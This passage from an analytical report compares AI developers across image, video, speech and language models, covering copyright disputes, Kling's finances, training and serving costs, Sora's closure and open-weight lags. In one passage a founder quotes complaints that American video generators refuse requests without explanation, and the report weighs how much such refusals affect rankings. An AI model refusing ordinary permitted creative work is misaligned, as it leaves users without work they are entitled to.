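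The suit against ByteDance raises the separate issue of how a company obtained its footage. In its motion to dismiss the original complaint, which the plaintiffs have since amended, ByteDance (2026) describes the only claim as one under the American law against bypassing technical access controls. A ruling that training is fair use might not dispose of such a claim. A similar claim against the music generator Udio survived in May, according to MLex's *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*.

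If such claims succeed, owning a platform would become more valuable, because a company that trains on its own users' uploads doesn't have to break into anyone else's site. That would help Google as much as ByteDance and Kuaishou. Companies without a platform, whether Chinese or American, would be in difficulty.

### The main disputes and where they stand

Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains that the studios' suits against Midjourney and MiniMax concentrate on the pictures and clips that users generate, although they also allege unauthorised copying for training. A developer can answer a complaint about outputs by blocking certain requests, but if a complaint about training succeeds, it could have to pay for material it has already used, or perhaps train a new model.

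| Dispute | Main target | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Motion Picture Association and ByteDance | Outputs | Agreement on safeguards, 17 August 2026 |
| Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal v. Midjourney | Outputs | Pending; studios opposed a bid to narrow the suit in August 2026 |
| Disney and other studios v. MiniMax | Outputs | Pending on 31 August 2026 |
| Ted Entertainment and others v. ByteDance | Training | Judge let the suit proceed in early October 2026 |
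| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Training | Pending on 31 August 2026 |
| Evox Productions v. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt | Training | Evox filed the suit by July 2026 |

The status of the MiniMax and Getty cases comes from a map of American lawsuits on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI litigation. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported the October ruling, which lets the case continue but does not decide whether ByteDance did anything wrong.

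Midjourney's defence relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for copying by their customers. The studios reply that the decision still lets them sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney wins this point, developers will have less reason to block users' requests.

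On 20 February 2026, about a week after Seedance 2.0 launched, the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over the model. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI company. The association never sued, and six months later the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding. They committed to a shared framework for safeguards on Seedance and ByteDance's image model Seedream in products that include TikTok and CapCut, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). Neither side mentioned training data or payment in its statement.

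The actors' union SAG-AFTRA separately objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, SpaceDaily reported in February. ByteDance's block on real faces in CapCut uploads addresses part of that complaint. But the union isn't a party to the August agreement, and the published statements deal with intellectual property, not likenesses.

Disney has also tried licensing. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes an agreement that lets OpenAI's Sora and ChatGPT Images generate certain Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. This could have let an American developer offer characters that its Chinese rivals could offer only by risking a lawsuit. But OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, partly because of its high computing costs, leaving no product for the video part of the licence.

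### Legal risk in training, release and use

So far, legal pressure has visibly changed what people may do with the models. Its effect on training and release is much less clear.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 at the end of July, more than two weeks before its agreement with the studios. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that the new model came with protections for intellectual property. The unresolved dispute didn't stop the release, but it may have delayed it. Seedance 2.5 came five and a half months after 2.0, compared with two months between 1.5 Pro and 2.0. This is weak evidence that the dispute caused a delay, because it is only one interval and ByteDance was also struggling to meet demand for 2.0.

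Ben Chiang, the founder of Director AI, told the Financial Times that American tools "constantly run into errors" and refuse requests without explaining why. He thinks their stricter controls also make the results less realistic. Even if a model usually produces good clips, a studio with a deadline can't use it for a scene it refuses to generate.

Refusals alone are unlikely to have put Seedance 2.0 in first place, however. On Arena's May board, its lead over Google's Veo 3.1 was equivalent to winning 62% of votes between the two. If the models were equally good, Seedance refused nothing and every refusal by Veo counted as a defeat, Veo would have had to refuse 24% of all prompts to lose by that much. Veo 3.1 had also led the board that winter, so unless Google tightened its rules in the meantime, refusals can't explain why it fell behind.

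The difference in rules may now be shrinking, since ByteDance has accepted safeguards and its agreement with the studios covers the products where most Western users would encounter Seedance. If ByteDance's advantage came mainly from looser rules, the new restrictions should have hurt its position. Google did regain first place in June, but with a much better model, so it is unclear from the ranking whether ByteDance's restrictions contributed.

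### Kling's revenue and financing

The best commercial evidence comes from Kuaishou's Kling, because the company has published figures for it. Kling had revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan ($160 million) in 2025 and lost 1.9 billion yuan, according to Huxiu (虎嗅). Its annualised revenue, a month's sales multiplied by 12, passed $300 million in January 2026 and reached $500 million in March.

Growth then seems to have stopped. DoNews puts Kling's second-quarter revenue at just over 850 million yuan, more than triple the figure a year earlier but equivalent to about $500 million a year, the same annual rate as in March. Brokers expected the third quarter to be flat as well, though Kuaishou's published statement gives no figure for Kling. DoNews also says Kling grew almost 90% in the third quarter, but Kuaishou attributes that growth to Wanqing, its platform for hosting AI models.

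The pause came while Seedance 2.0 was spreading and had higher ratings than Kling. Sales then picked up after Kuaishou opened Kling 4.0 to everyone in October, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026), which attributes the revenue to both business customers and professional subscribers. This timing suggests that model quality affects sales, but price, marketing or ByteDance's capacity shortage could also explain it.

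That shortage is a good reason not to rank models by revenue. The Financial Times reports that Seedance 2.0 users faced limits and long waits, and that ByteDance asked some American business customers to commit about $2 million upfront. A company with the best model can turn away buyers, who may go to the second-best. Revenue can also fail to reflect quality when a company abandons a strong model, as OpenAI did with Sora only two months after its best version had tied for first place on Arena.

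Revenue shows that many customers find a model good enough to keep paying for, and by that measure Kling was a success long before version 4.0. But revenue doesn't show that Kling is ahead of competing models, or that people buy it because of Kuaishou's video library.

Investment is even weaker evidence. On 30 October 2026 Kuaishou announced that Kling's financing had closed at 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), according to *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026). Two investors had failed to pay about 645 million yuan they had promised. The deal valued Kling at $15 billion before the new money, 30 times its annualised revenue in March. 信報's *快手:可靈AI獲投資者注資30億美元 估值150億美元* lists 2025 revenue, the March sales rate and the industry's prospects as the basis for this valuation.

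The terms also protect investors if Kling hasn't listed on a stock exchange within about five years. They can then demand their money back with simple interest of 8% a year. An investor who put in 100 million yuan would get back 140 million after five years, provided that Kling could pay. Investors with this protection can accept a higher valuation than those buying ordinary shares.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all took part, but their stakes are only 1.38%, 0.56% and 0.28%. Alibaba and Tencent develop their own video models, so such small stakes are weak evidence that they consider Kling's technology better.

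In mid-November DoNews remarked that Kling was worth more than its parent company, Kuaishou. Kling's valuation had barely changed since July, when it equalled about 76% of Kuaishou's market value, so the reversal mostly reflects a fall in Kuaishou's share price. The shares dropped another 11.3% on 20 November, after Kuaishou reported a quarterly loss of 960 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Kuaishou still owns about two-thirds of Kling, so stock-market investors evidently doubt the valuation at which private investors bought in.

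## Explanations from compute, company priorities and shared technology

In November 2026 Sand.ai, a start-up with no video platform, took first place on one of the video leaderboards. No company of its size came near first place on Arena's text leaderboard that year. One possible reason is the cost of training. If image, video and speech models are much cheaper to train than the best language models, small companies can compete, and so can Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips.

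### Training budgets

Language models can cost far more to train than image, video and speech generators. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025, using 246 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Epoch AI lists this as the largest known training run. But training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so some later models with undisclosed budgets have probably passed it.

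For video, *Seaweed-7B* (2025) reports that training a ByteDance research model with 7 billion parameters took 665,000 H100-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that MiniMax spent $18 million on training Hailuo 02, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reports a cost of just under $200,000 for its model, more than half of it for training on low-resolution clips. For images, *Z-Image* (2025) reports a total cost of under $630,000 for a model with 6 billion parameters.

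| Model | Medium | Chip-hours | Training cost | Grok 4's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Language | 246 million (H100) | $490 million | 1 |
| Hailuo 02 (MiniMax) | Video | No figure | $18 million | 27 |
| Seaweed-7B (ByteDance) | Video | 665,000 (H100) | $1.3 million | 370 |
| Z-Image (Alibaba) | Images | 314,000 (H800) | $0.6 million | 780 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | 100,000 (H200) | $0.2 million | 2,500 |

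Seaweed-7B and Grok 4 are the easiest pair to compare, because both figures are in H100-hours. At about $2 an hour, Seaweed-7B's 665,000 hours cost $1.3 million. Grok 4 took 370 times as many hours. A company with 1,000 H100s could train Seaweed-7B in 28 days, but would need 28 years to train Grok 4.

That comparison exaggerates the typical difference, because Seaweed-7B is a mid-sized research model and Grok 4 was the largest language model of its time. Hailuo 02 is a fairer example because it was a commercial product that brought in much of MiniMax's revenue. Grok 4 cost 27 times as much as Hailuo 02, with an interval of 10 to 98 times. Video models have also grown since 2025. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 has nearly 70 times as many parameters as Seaweed-7B.

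The final training run is only part of a model's cost, since developers first spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research computing. If the share was the same for Seaweed-7B, the whole project would have cost about $6 million, or about 0.1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

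Electricity use follows a similar pattern across the whole industry. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) gives a median estimate of about 240 gigawatt-hours for training 20 to 40 text-to-video models in 2026, including failed and preliminary runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run alone used 310 gigawatt-hours. The video figure is rough because it is extrapolated from a few published runs of fairly small models.

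Speech developers publish fewer training budgets, but their models can be very small. Kokoro, the best open-weight speech model of early 2025, has about 1/85 as many parameters as Seaweed-7B, so it was probably cheaper to train than any model in the table.

### Entrants and export controls

Video appears to have fewer competitors than text, although it should have more if cheap training lets more companies compete. Arena added models from about 27 developers to its text leaderboard in a single year, compared with about 13 for text-to-video. Coignion and colleagues also counted 27 laboratories that trained and released a commercial video model, but over a longer period, between 2024 and late 2026.

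Small language models are also cheap to train, so high costs make it hard to lead in language models but not to enter the field. A better test of the cost explanation is therefore which companies get close to first place. In speech synthesis, where models are small, five companies did so within a year, three of them voice specialists. In video, start-ups such as MiniMax and Sand.ai reached the top group. But in image generation only Google and OpenAI got that close on Arena, even though an image model can cost less than a million dollars to train. Cheap training therefore fits the results for speech and video much better than those for images.

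Export controls, the American rules that limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, can also rule out a frontier language model while only delaying an image model. Alibaba trained its image model Z-Image on H800s, which NVIDIA designed for China under the first version of the rules. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. Training Z-Image would take 13 days on 1,000 H800s and just over four months on 100. Training the language model Grok 4 would take a little over three months on 100,000 H100s and almost three years on 10,000, by which time the model would be obsolete.

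Something other than the compute needed to train an image model must account for Chinese developers' lag in images. They were about ten months behind in September, compared with about six in language models. If training chips were the main constraint, they should trail less in images, because image models take less compute to train. Video and speech fit that explanation better, since Chinese developers were level or ahead in video for part of 2026 and close to level in speech until Eleven v4.

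### The cost of serving video

Training is a one-off expense, whereas serving a model costs money every time somebody makes a clip. Video is costly to serve because of its size. Most current video generators cut a clip into tokens, typically blocks a few frames deep and 16 pixels wide and high. In the model that Coignion and colleagues use,

tokens = (1 + seconds × frames per second / 4) × (height / 16) × (width / 16)

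At 24 frames a second, a five-second clip at 480p has about 49,000 tokens and a ten-second clip at 720p has about 220,000. The generator compares every token with every other, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. The longer, sharper clip has four and a half times as many tokens but needs 20 times as much of this computation, which the generator repeats at each of about 50 noise-removal steps.

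Serving accounts for about two thirds of the electricity that text-to-video services use, and training for one third. The average clip takes about two minutes to generate on an H100, which costs about 7 cents at $2 an hour. Kuaishou's Kling was producing about 30 million clips a month at the end of 2025. At that rate, a month of clips would cost about $2 million, more than the whole Seaweed-7B training run. Customers pay much more for clips from the best models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists a price of $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0 at 720p with sound, or $3 for a ten-second clip.

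High serving costs also help keep training budgets low. *Seaweed-7B* argues that these costs favour small and medium-sized models, because a larger model costs more to run for every clip.

Export controls probably matter more for serving models than for training them. ByteDance trained the best video model of spring 2026 but could not serve everyone who wanted it. It may also need more computing per clip than Google does. Coignion and colleagues cite another group's estimates that one clip uses 40 watt-hours on Google's Veo 3.1, 102 on ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 and 383 on Alibaba's open-weight Wan 2.1. That group calculated the figures from the models' designs and observable behaviour rather than measuring energy use directly, and the figures don't cover Seedance 2.0.

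The company that serves the most video doesn't necessarily have the best model. xAI reported that Grok Imagine generated 1.245 billion clips in the 30 days before 2 February 2026. Grok Imagine makes about four variations for each request, but even counting each set of four as one video, that is a rate of 3.8 billion a year, more than all the other services with published figures combined. At the time, Google and OpenAI were tied for first place on Arena's text-to-video board.

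### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI left the video business soon afterwards, announcing on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, it explained that "As we focus and compute demand grows", the research team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the closing date for the developer interface was 24 September.

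Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI was prioritizing business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The closure also ended its agreement with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora's daily users had fallen from about a million to fewer than 500,000 and that it was losing about $1 million a day. In the passage Kotaku quotes, the loss figure comes from one unnamed "person familiar with the matter". Sacra's *Why Sora failed* gives an estimate of $15 million a day, based on each ten-second clip costing $1.30 and taking 40 minutes of chip time.

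The number of clips gives a rough check on both estimates. At $1.30 each, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or 23 for each of 500,000 users. The Journal's figure would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one or two per user, which is more plausible for early 2026. Coignion and colleagues collected Sora's public feed from February to April and found about 61,000 new videos a day. Users may have kept many more private, but probably not 11 million a day. Most of the public videos were five seconds long and low resolution, so $1.30 is probably too high for a typical one. Sacra's estimate may still be closer for the autumn of 2025, when the app was most popular.

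OpenAI could have afforded the smaller loss of $1 million a day, which is about 1% of what it spent in 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives that spending as about $34 billion, citing audited figures from the Financial Times. But the loss comes to $365 million a year, three quarters of what Grok 4 cost to train, so the chips running Sora had a valuable alternative use.

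The Decoder, which also relies on the Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models and moved computing power to coding, business and agent products. If video training costs are similar to those in the table above, most of the saving came from no longer generating clips for users. Other changes that spring also suggest that OpenAI was doing fewer things. For example, *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* mentions a plan to combine its browser, coding tool and ChatGPT in one desktop application.

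### Leads by absence

A developer has a lead by absence if it is ahead because a capable rival has stopped competing. The ratings alone can't show this, because a company that stops releasing models falls a month further behind each month, just like one that keeps trying and fails.

China's lead in video in spring 2026 began before OpenAI closed Sora, so the closure doesn't explain it. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 nearly six weeks before OpenAI announced the closure, and overtook OpenAI while it was still competing. Based on Arena's spring ratings, Seedance 2.0 would win about 63% of votes against Sora 2 Pro.

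OpenAI's exit could still have lengthened China's lead by removing a possible successor to Sora 2. But OpenAI had taken nine months to get from the first public Sora to Sora 2, and at that pace the next version would have arrived in June 2026, after Google had regained the lead. This estimate is based on a single interval, and OpenAI might have moved faster after losing first place.

Google's behaviour is the stronger evidence that OpenAI's absence explains little of either Chinese lead. Google kept investing in video and released Gemini Omni Flash eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. China's lead on Arena should have lasted if American developers had simply lost interest in video, but it did not. Google was also still competing when Chinese models returned to the top of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard over the summer.

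The exit made the American position more fragile. In January, two American companies were level at the top in video, so if one had released a model late, the other would still have led. Since March, the American lead on Arena has depended almost entirely on when Google releases its models.

Speech has a better example of a lead that exists because a competitor was absent. OpenAI's highest-rated voice in August 2026 was a model from November 2023, so Inworld and Speechify's long lead over OpenAI is weak evidence of what OpenAI could build. Comparing their ratings with Google's is more informative, because Google released new voices throughout the period.

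### Published methods and open weights

Companies such as MiniMax got so close to Google and ByteDance partly because most image and video generators use the same few public methods.

Latent diffusion, which researchers in Germany published in 2021, greatly reduces the computation needed. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress pictures and restore them, shrinks the picture before diffusion begins. The generator then removes noise from the compressed version, and the autoencoder expands the result. One video autoencoder that *Seaweed-7B* describes takes a block 16 pixels wide and high across four frames and reduces its 3,072 colour values to 48 numbers, so the generator handles one sixty-fourth as much data.

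The diffusion transformer, introduced in 2022, uses a transformer, the design behind language models, to estimate noise in place of an older type of network. Each token of a picture or clip can then influence every other, which helps a coat stay red throughout a video. Developers could also reuse the software and engineering techniques created for language models.

Flow matching, also from 2022, simplifies the path between noise and picture. Ordinary diffusion mixes picture and noise in proportions *a* and *b* that follow a chosen schedule. In its most common form, flow matching uses a straight line:

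noisy picture = (1 − *t*) × picture + *t* × noise

Here *t* runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The model learns to estimate the noise minus the picture, which is the direction the mixture moves as *t* grows. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Straighter paths need fewer steps, which makes serving cheaper.

*Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers have adapted image generation methods to video. They extend an image network to handle a sequence of frames, for example by letting tokens in one frame use information from tokens in others. The body of public research is large and growing. Hu and colleagues counted 44 papers on video generation with diffusion at three leading computer vision conferences in 2023 and 321 in 2025.

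Such papers also report which choices worked, so competitors can adopt them without paying for the experiments. ByteDance found that compressing clips more in the autoencoder gave better results than merging tokens later, for the same amount of computation. It also found that its captioning model's accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when the model wrote a detailed description before a short one.

According to studies that Coignion and colleagues cite, developing OLMo, a language model built with a mature method, took about half as many resources as its final training run. The same studies put the figure at up to 40 times the final run for Kyutai's Moshi, whose design for live speech was new. A company that follows Moshi's published design can skip much of that development work.

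Denain and Wu looked for this effect in company accounts. If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. As predicted, the share was higher at MiniMax (22.6%) than at OpenAI (9.6%), but it was only 12.3% at the Chinese language-model company Z.ai. MiniMax's high share comes mostly from its Hailuo video models. Without them it falls to about 12%, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Video developers may therefore be able to copy more than language-model developers can, but three companies are far too few to establish this.

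Open weights help followers even more, because they can start from a finished model. Pika and Video Rebirth apparently started from MiniMax H3, and within about three months they had versions that would win 45% and 48% of votes against the original.

Shared technology is a better explanation for why many companies are close behind the leaders than for why lead times differ between media. Language-model developers also publish methods and weights, and the transformer has been public since 2017. Image generation has had public methods and strong open-weight models since 2022, yet in autumn 2026 its open-weight models were ten to 12 months behind the best models, compared with the four to six months that Epoch AI found for language models that spring. The leading developers also publish less than they used to. ByteDance described Seedance 1.0 in a technical report but has not disclosed the size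 or training methods of the much better Seedance 2.0.

### Generators built on language models

Some newer image generators are harder to copy because they draw on their developers' language models, while early ones used a fairly small network to turn the prompt into numbers. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, its best language model at the time. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini Omni also draw on their companies' language models.

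To make a poster of the water cycle with labels in Polish, an image generator has to include the right stages, put them in order, spell "parowanie" (evaporation) correctly and leave room for each label. A large language model has already learned the science and the Polish, whereas a model trained only on captioned pictures has to learn both from whatever posters are in its training data.

This could explain why Chinese image models lag. Z-Image's budget of $630,000 covers an image model, but a generator built on Gemini 3 Pro also benefits from Google's spending on Gemini. Export controls that hold back Chinese language models could then indirectly hold back image models, even if the image part is cheap to train. The largest jumps in image ratings since early 2025 fit this account, because GPT Image 1, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 2 all came from companies with leading language models. But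 OpenAI and Google also have more money and staff than most of their rivals, so their language models may explain only part of these jumps.

Image and text rankings match only loosely, which suggests that image quality doesn't depend directly on the quality of the language model. OpenAI has led Arena's image board since April 2026, but it didn't come within the margin of error of first place on the text board in the year to November. Google regained first place for text in October but not for images. Google's case is weaker evidence because the name of its new image model that month, Nano Banana 2.1, suggests an update of an older model rather than a generator built on Gemini 4.

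Anthropic led the text leaderboard for almost eight months but sells no image or video generator. A company with an excellent language model therefore doesn't automatically compete in other media. It has to decide to commit staff and chips to them, and OpenAI closed Sora partly to compete with Anthropic in coding and business software. Anthropic's absence doesn't show how good an image generator from the company would be.

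Microsoft's example suggests that a company can rank highly in image generation without a top language model of its own. One of its image models reached second place on Arena, although the company was never near first place on the text board during the year. Microsoft is an awkward test case, however, because its partnership with OpenAI has given it access to OpenAI's technology.

xAI is a cleaner one. It paid for the largest known language-model training run, and it develops its own image and video models. Its best image model was four months behind GPT Image 2, and it has not led on Arena's text, image or video boards in the past year. Spending heavily on language models evidently doesn't guarantee a lead in any of the three.

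Black Forest Labs, whose founders include inventors of latent diffusion, sells image models and no chatbot. It had the best image model in August 2024, before OpenAI and Google began building image generators on their language models. It has not led since. In the September 2026 ratings, its FLUX.2 [flex] was 73 points below Nano Banana Pro and would win about 40% of votes against it. FLUX.2 uses an open-weight model from the French company Mistral to read prompts, so Black Forest Labs did not have to train a language model to get that close. Any image developer can do the same, so none needs to be further behind in language than the best open-weight model.

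The connection with language models is even weaker in video. Google improved a great deal with Gemini Omni Flash, but ByteDance, whose language models were not among the leaders, had made an even larger jump with Seedance 2.0 a few months earlier. Voters on the video boards mostly judge short clips, in which movement and sound matter more than spelling or factual knowledge, so a better language model helps less. In speech synthesis the user supplies the exact words, and companies without a chatbot model have repeatedly taken first place.

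## Whether language-model lead estimates carry over

Lead estimates for language models are older and more careful than those for other media, so it is tempting to reuse them. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same companies, chips and researchers produce language models and generators of images, video and speech.
2. Followers catch up by the same routes in every medium: published methods, open weights and training on the leader's outputs.
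3. A lag measured among language models should therefore predict the lag elsewhere.

The conclusion that language-model lead estimates carry over to image, video and speech generation could mean that the order of developers is the same, that the gaps between them are the same number of months, or that the gaps follow the same trend. These are separate claims, since the same company could lead in every medium by very different margins, or the gaps could shrink in every medium while still differing in size.

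### Order, months and trend

The table shows how many months the best recent models lagged on the day of their release. The last column uses Arena, except for speech, where it uses Artificial Analysis.

| Medium | Best open-weight model behind closed ones | Best Chinese model behind American ones | First place in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026) | 2 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026) | Google |
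| Images | 12 (Ming-Image-0.2-Design, Nov 2026) | 8 (Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, Jul 2026) | OpenAI |
| Video | 5 to 6 (MiniMax H3, Aug 2026) | None; ahead (Seedance 2.0, Feb 2026) | Google |
| Speech synthesis | 5 (Fish Audio S2 Pro, Mar 2026) | 0 (Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, Jul 2026) | ElevenLabs |

The text figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which calculates backward lags on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Language lags are usually longer on the ECI. For example, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's count and 4.4 months behind on the ECI.

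The ranking of broad groups carries over better than the ranking of companies. Closed models are ahead of open-weight ones in all four rows, with the main exception being the recognition of short English recordings. American models are ahead of Chinese ones in text and images, but the table shows no such lead in video or speech. The leading company differs from row to row, and in text it also depends on the measure. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, three points behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), while Arena's voters ranked it first.

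The language-model lag carries over in some cases. Kimi K3 was about four months behind on the ECI at release, and open-weight video and speech models were within a month or two of that lag at their own release. Open-weight image models were eight months further behind. The four-month estimate doesn't fit Chinese developers in any of the three media, since they were further behind in images, level in speech and ahead in video.

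Comparisons on a single date can mislead because the lag depends partly on how recently an open-weight model was released. On 3 December the best open-weight language model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind closed models, while open-weight video models had been about nine months behind in late November. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a month old, whereas the video model MiniMax H3 was almost four months old. In mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the best open-weight language model in Epoch AI's published September ratings was still Kimi K3. A closed model had first matched it more than seven months earlier, so the language lag that week would have been a much better estimate of the video lag.

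Of the language-model estimates, the trend carries over least well. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the open-weight lag at release grew from seven months to 12 for image models and stayed near six months for video models. For language models, Raschka's figures show no steady direction: the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

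A trend in the lag is also harder to measure than the lag itself, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If each lag has an error of two months, the change between them has an error of 2.8 months. Changes in the tests add more uncertainty. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for every generation of language models, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The image ratings have the same weakness, because voters in 2026 judged models from 2022 on prompts meant for newer models.

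### Shared companies, chips and methods

Language models and image, video and speech generators come only partly from the same companies. Google competes near the top in all four, but Anthropic makes no image generator and ElevenLabs has no competing chatbot model.

Language, image, video and speech models use the same chips, and American developers have far more of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That seven-to-one ratio doesn't seem to determine lags by itself. If it did, Chinese developers should trail in every medium, and most where training takes the most compute, but their longest lag is in image generation, where training takes little compute.

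When a company uses the same chips for language models and video, its rankings in the two can diverge. OpenAI closed Sora and moved the computing power to other products, so its position in language models was a poor guide to its future in video.

The premise about shared routes is closer to the truth, but followers with the same routes available aren't necessarily equally fast. Amazon and Moonshot could read the same papers and download the same open models, yet on 3 December Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, a difference of nearly three months within one medium.

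### Lags for single skills

Language-model lags seem to differ from one skill to another, so they may not carry over to other media. Epoch AI's general estimate is four months, but in September 2026 it found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it found them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

The furniture test uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. To work out what somebody assembled wrongly, the model has to relate a flat picture to a three-dimensional object and to the instructions. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In an earlier, simpler and informal version, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the pieces of one item, gave models the manual and asked in which step each piece was first used.

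The cybersecurity figure comes from a version of the ECI fitted to security tests. Mantell and Stewart give Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, a score of 160. That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

Most of the difference between these results and the four-month figure probably comes from how and when Epoch AI measured, rather than from any unusual weakness of open-weight models at the two skills. The four-month figure is an average over January to May and uses a generous test for catching up; the stricter count gave six months. The skill figures are snapshots from the autumn, when open-weight models were further behind overall. Kimi K3's general lag on the ECI had grown to 6.6 months by the date of the furniture report and to 7.4 by the date of the cybersecurity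 report. If no better open-weight model had appeared by then, the lag on neither skill was clearly longer than the lag on the ECI.

The lag at release was shorter too. GLM-5.3 was in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it, and GPT-5.5 had then been out for less than four months.

Testing one open-weight model in several ways gives better evidence, because the release date is the same for every test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release.

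| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Just under 7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 6.9 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two cyber tests. The short tasks are 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, and models get five attempts at each. The simulated attacks require a model to work through a whole network on its own. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

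AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence, because they come from fewer tests and a model can stall because it hacks poorly or because it plans poorly over long periods. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows the same pattern. On the short tasks it matched a closed model five months older, but on the long attack it did worse than one seven months older. Open-weight models may lag more on long tasks than on short ones, whatever the subject.

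The Decoder reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a person. On 291 tasks, open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task that models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones could.

Two tests of spatial reasoning also disagree somewhat. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws the floor plan of each of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs. Kimi K3 ranks 20th of 34 models. The oldest closed model above it appears to be GPT-5.5, which would put Kimi K3's lag at 2.8 months at its release and five months by the date of the furniture report. The lag for open-weight models on the furniture test was about seven months. The companies also rank in a different order than on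 the ECI. Google has the top two models, and the better one, Gemini 4 Carbon, equals the human score of 0.586.

The measured lag for one open-weight model can double from three and a half months to seven depending on the test used. Applying a language-model estimate to another medium carries at least that much uncertainty.

### From video generators to world models

Some people make the inference in the other direction and treat a lead in video as an early sign of a lead in robotics or general AI. The link is supposed to be the world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. For a robot, it estimates

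P(next state | current state, action)

which is the probability of each possible outcome if the robot does a certain thing. With a good enough estimate, a robot can try out several ways of picking up a glass in simulation and choose one that doesn't break it.

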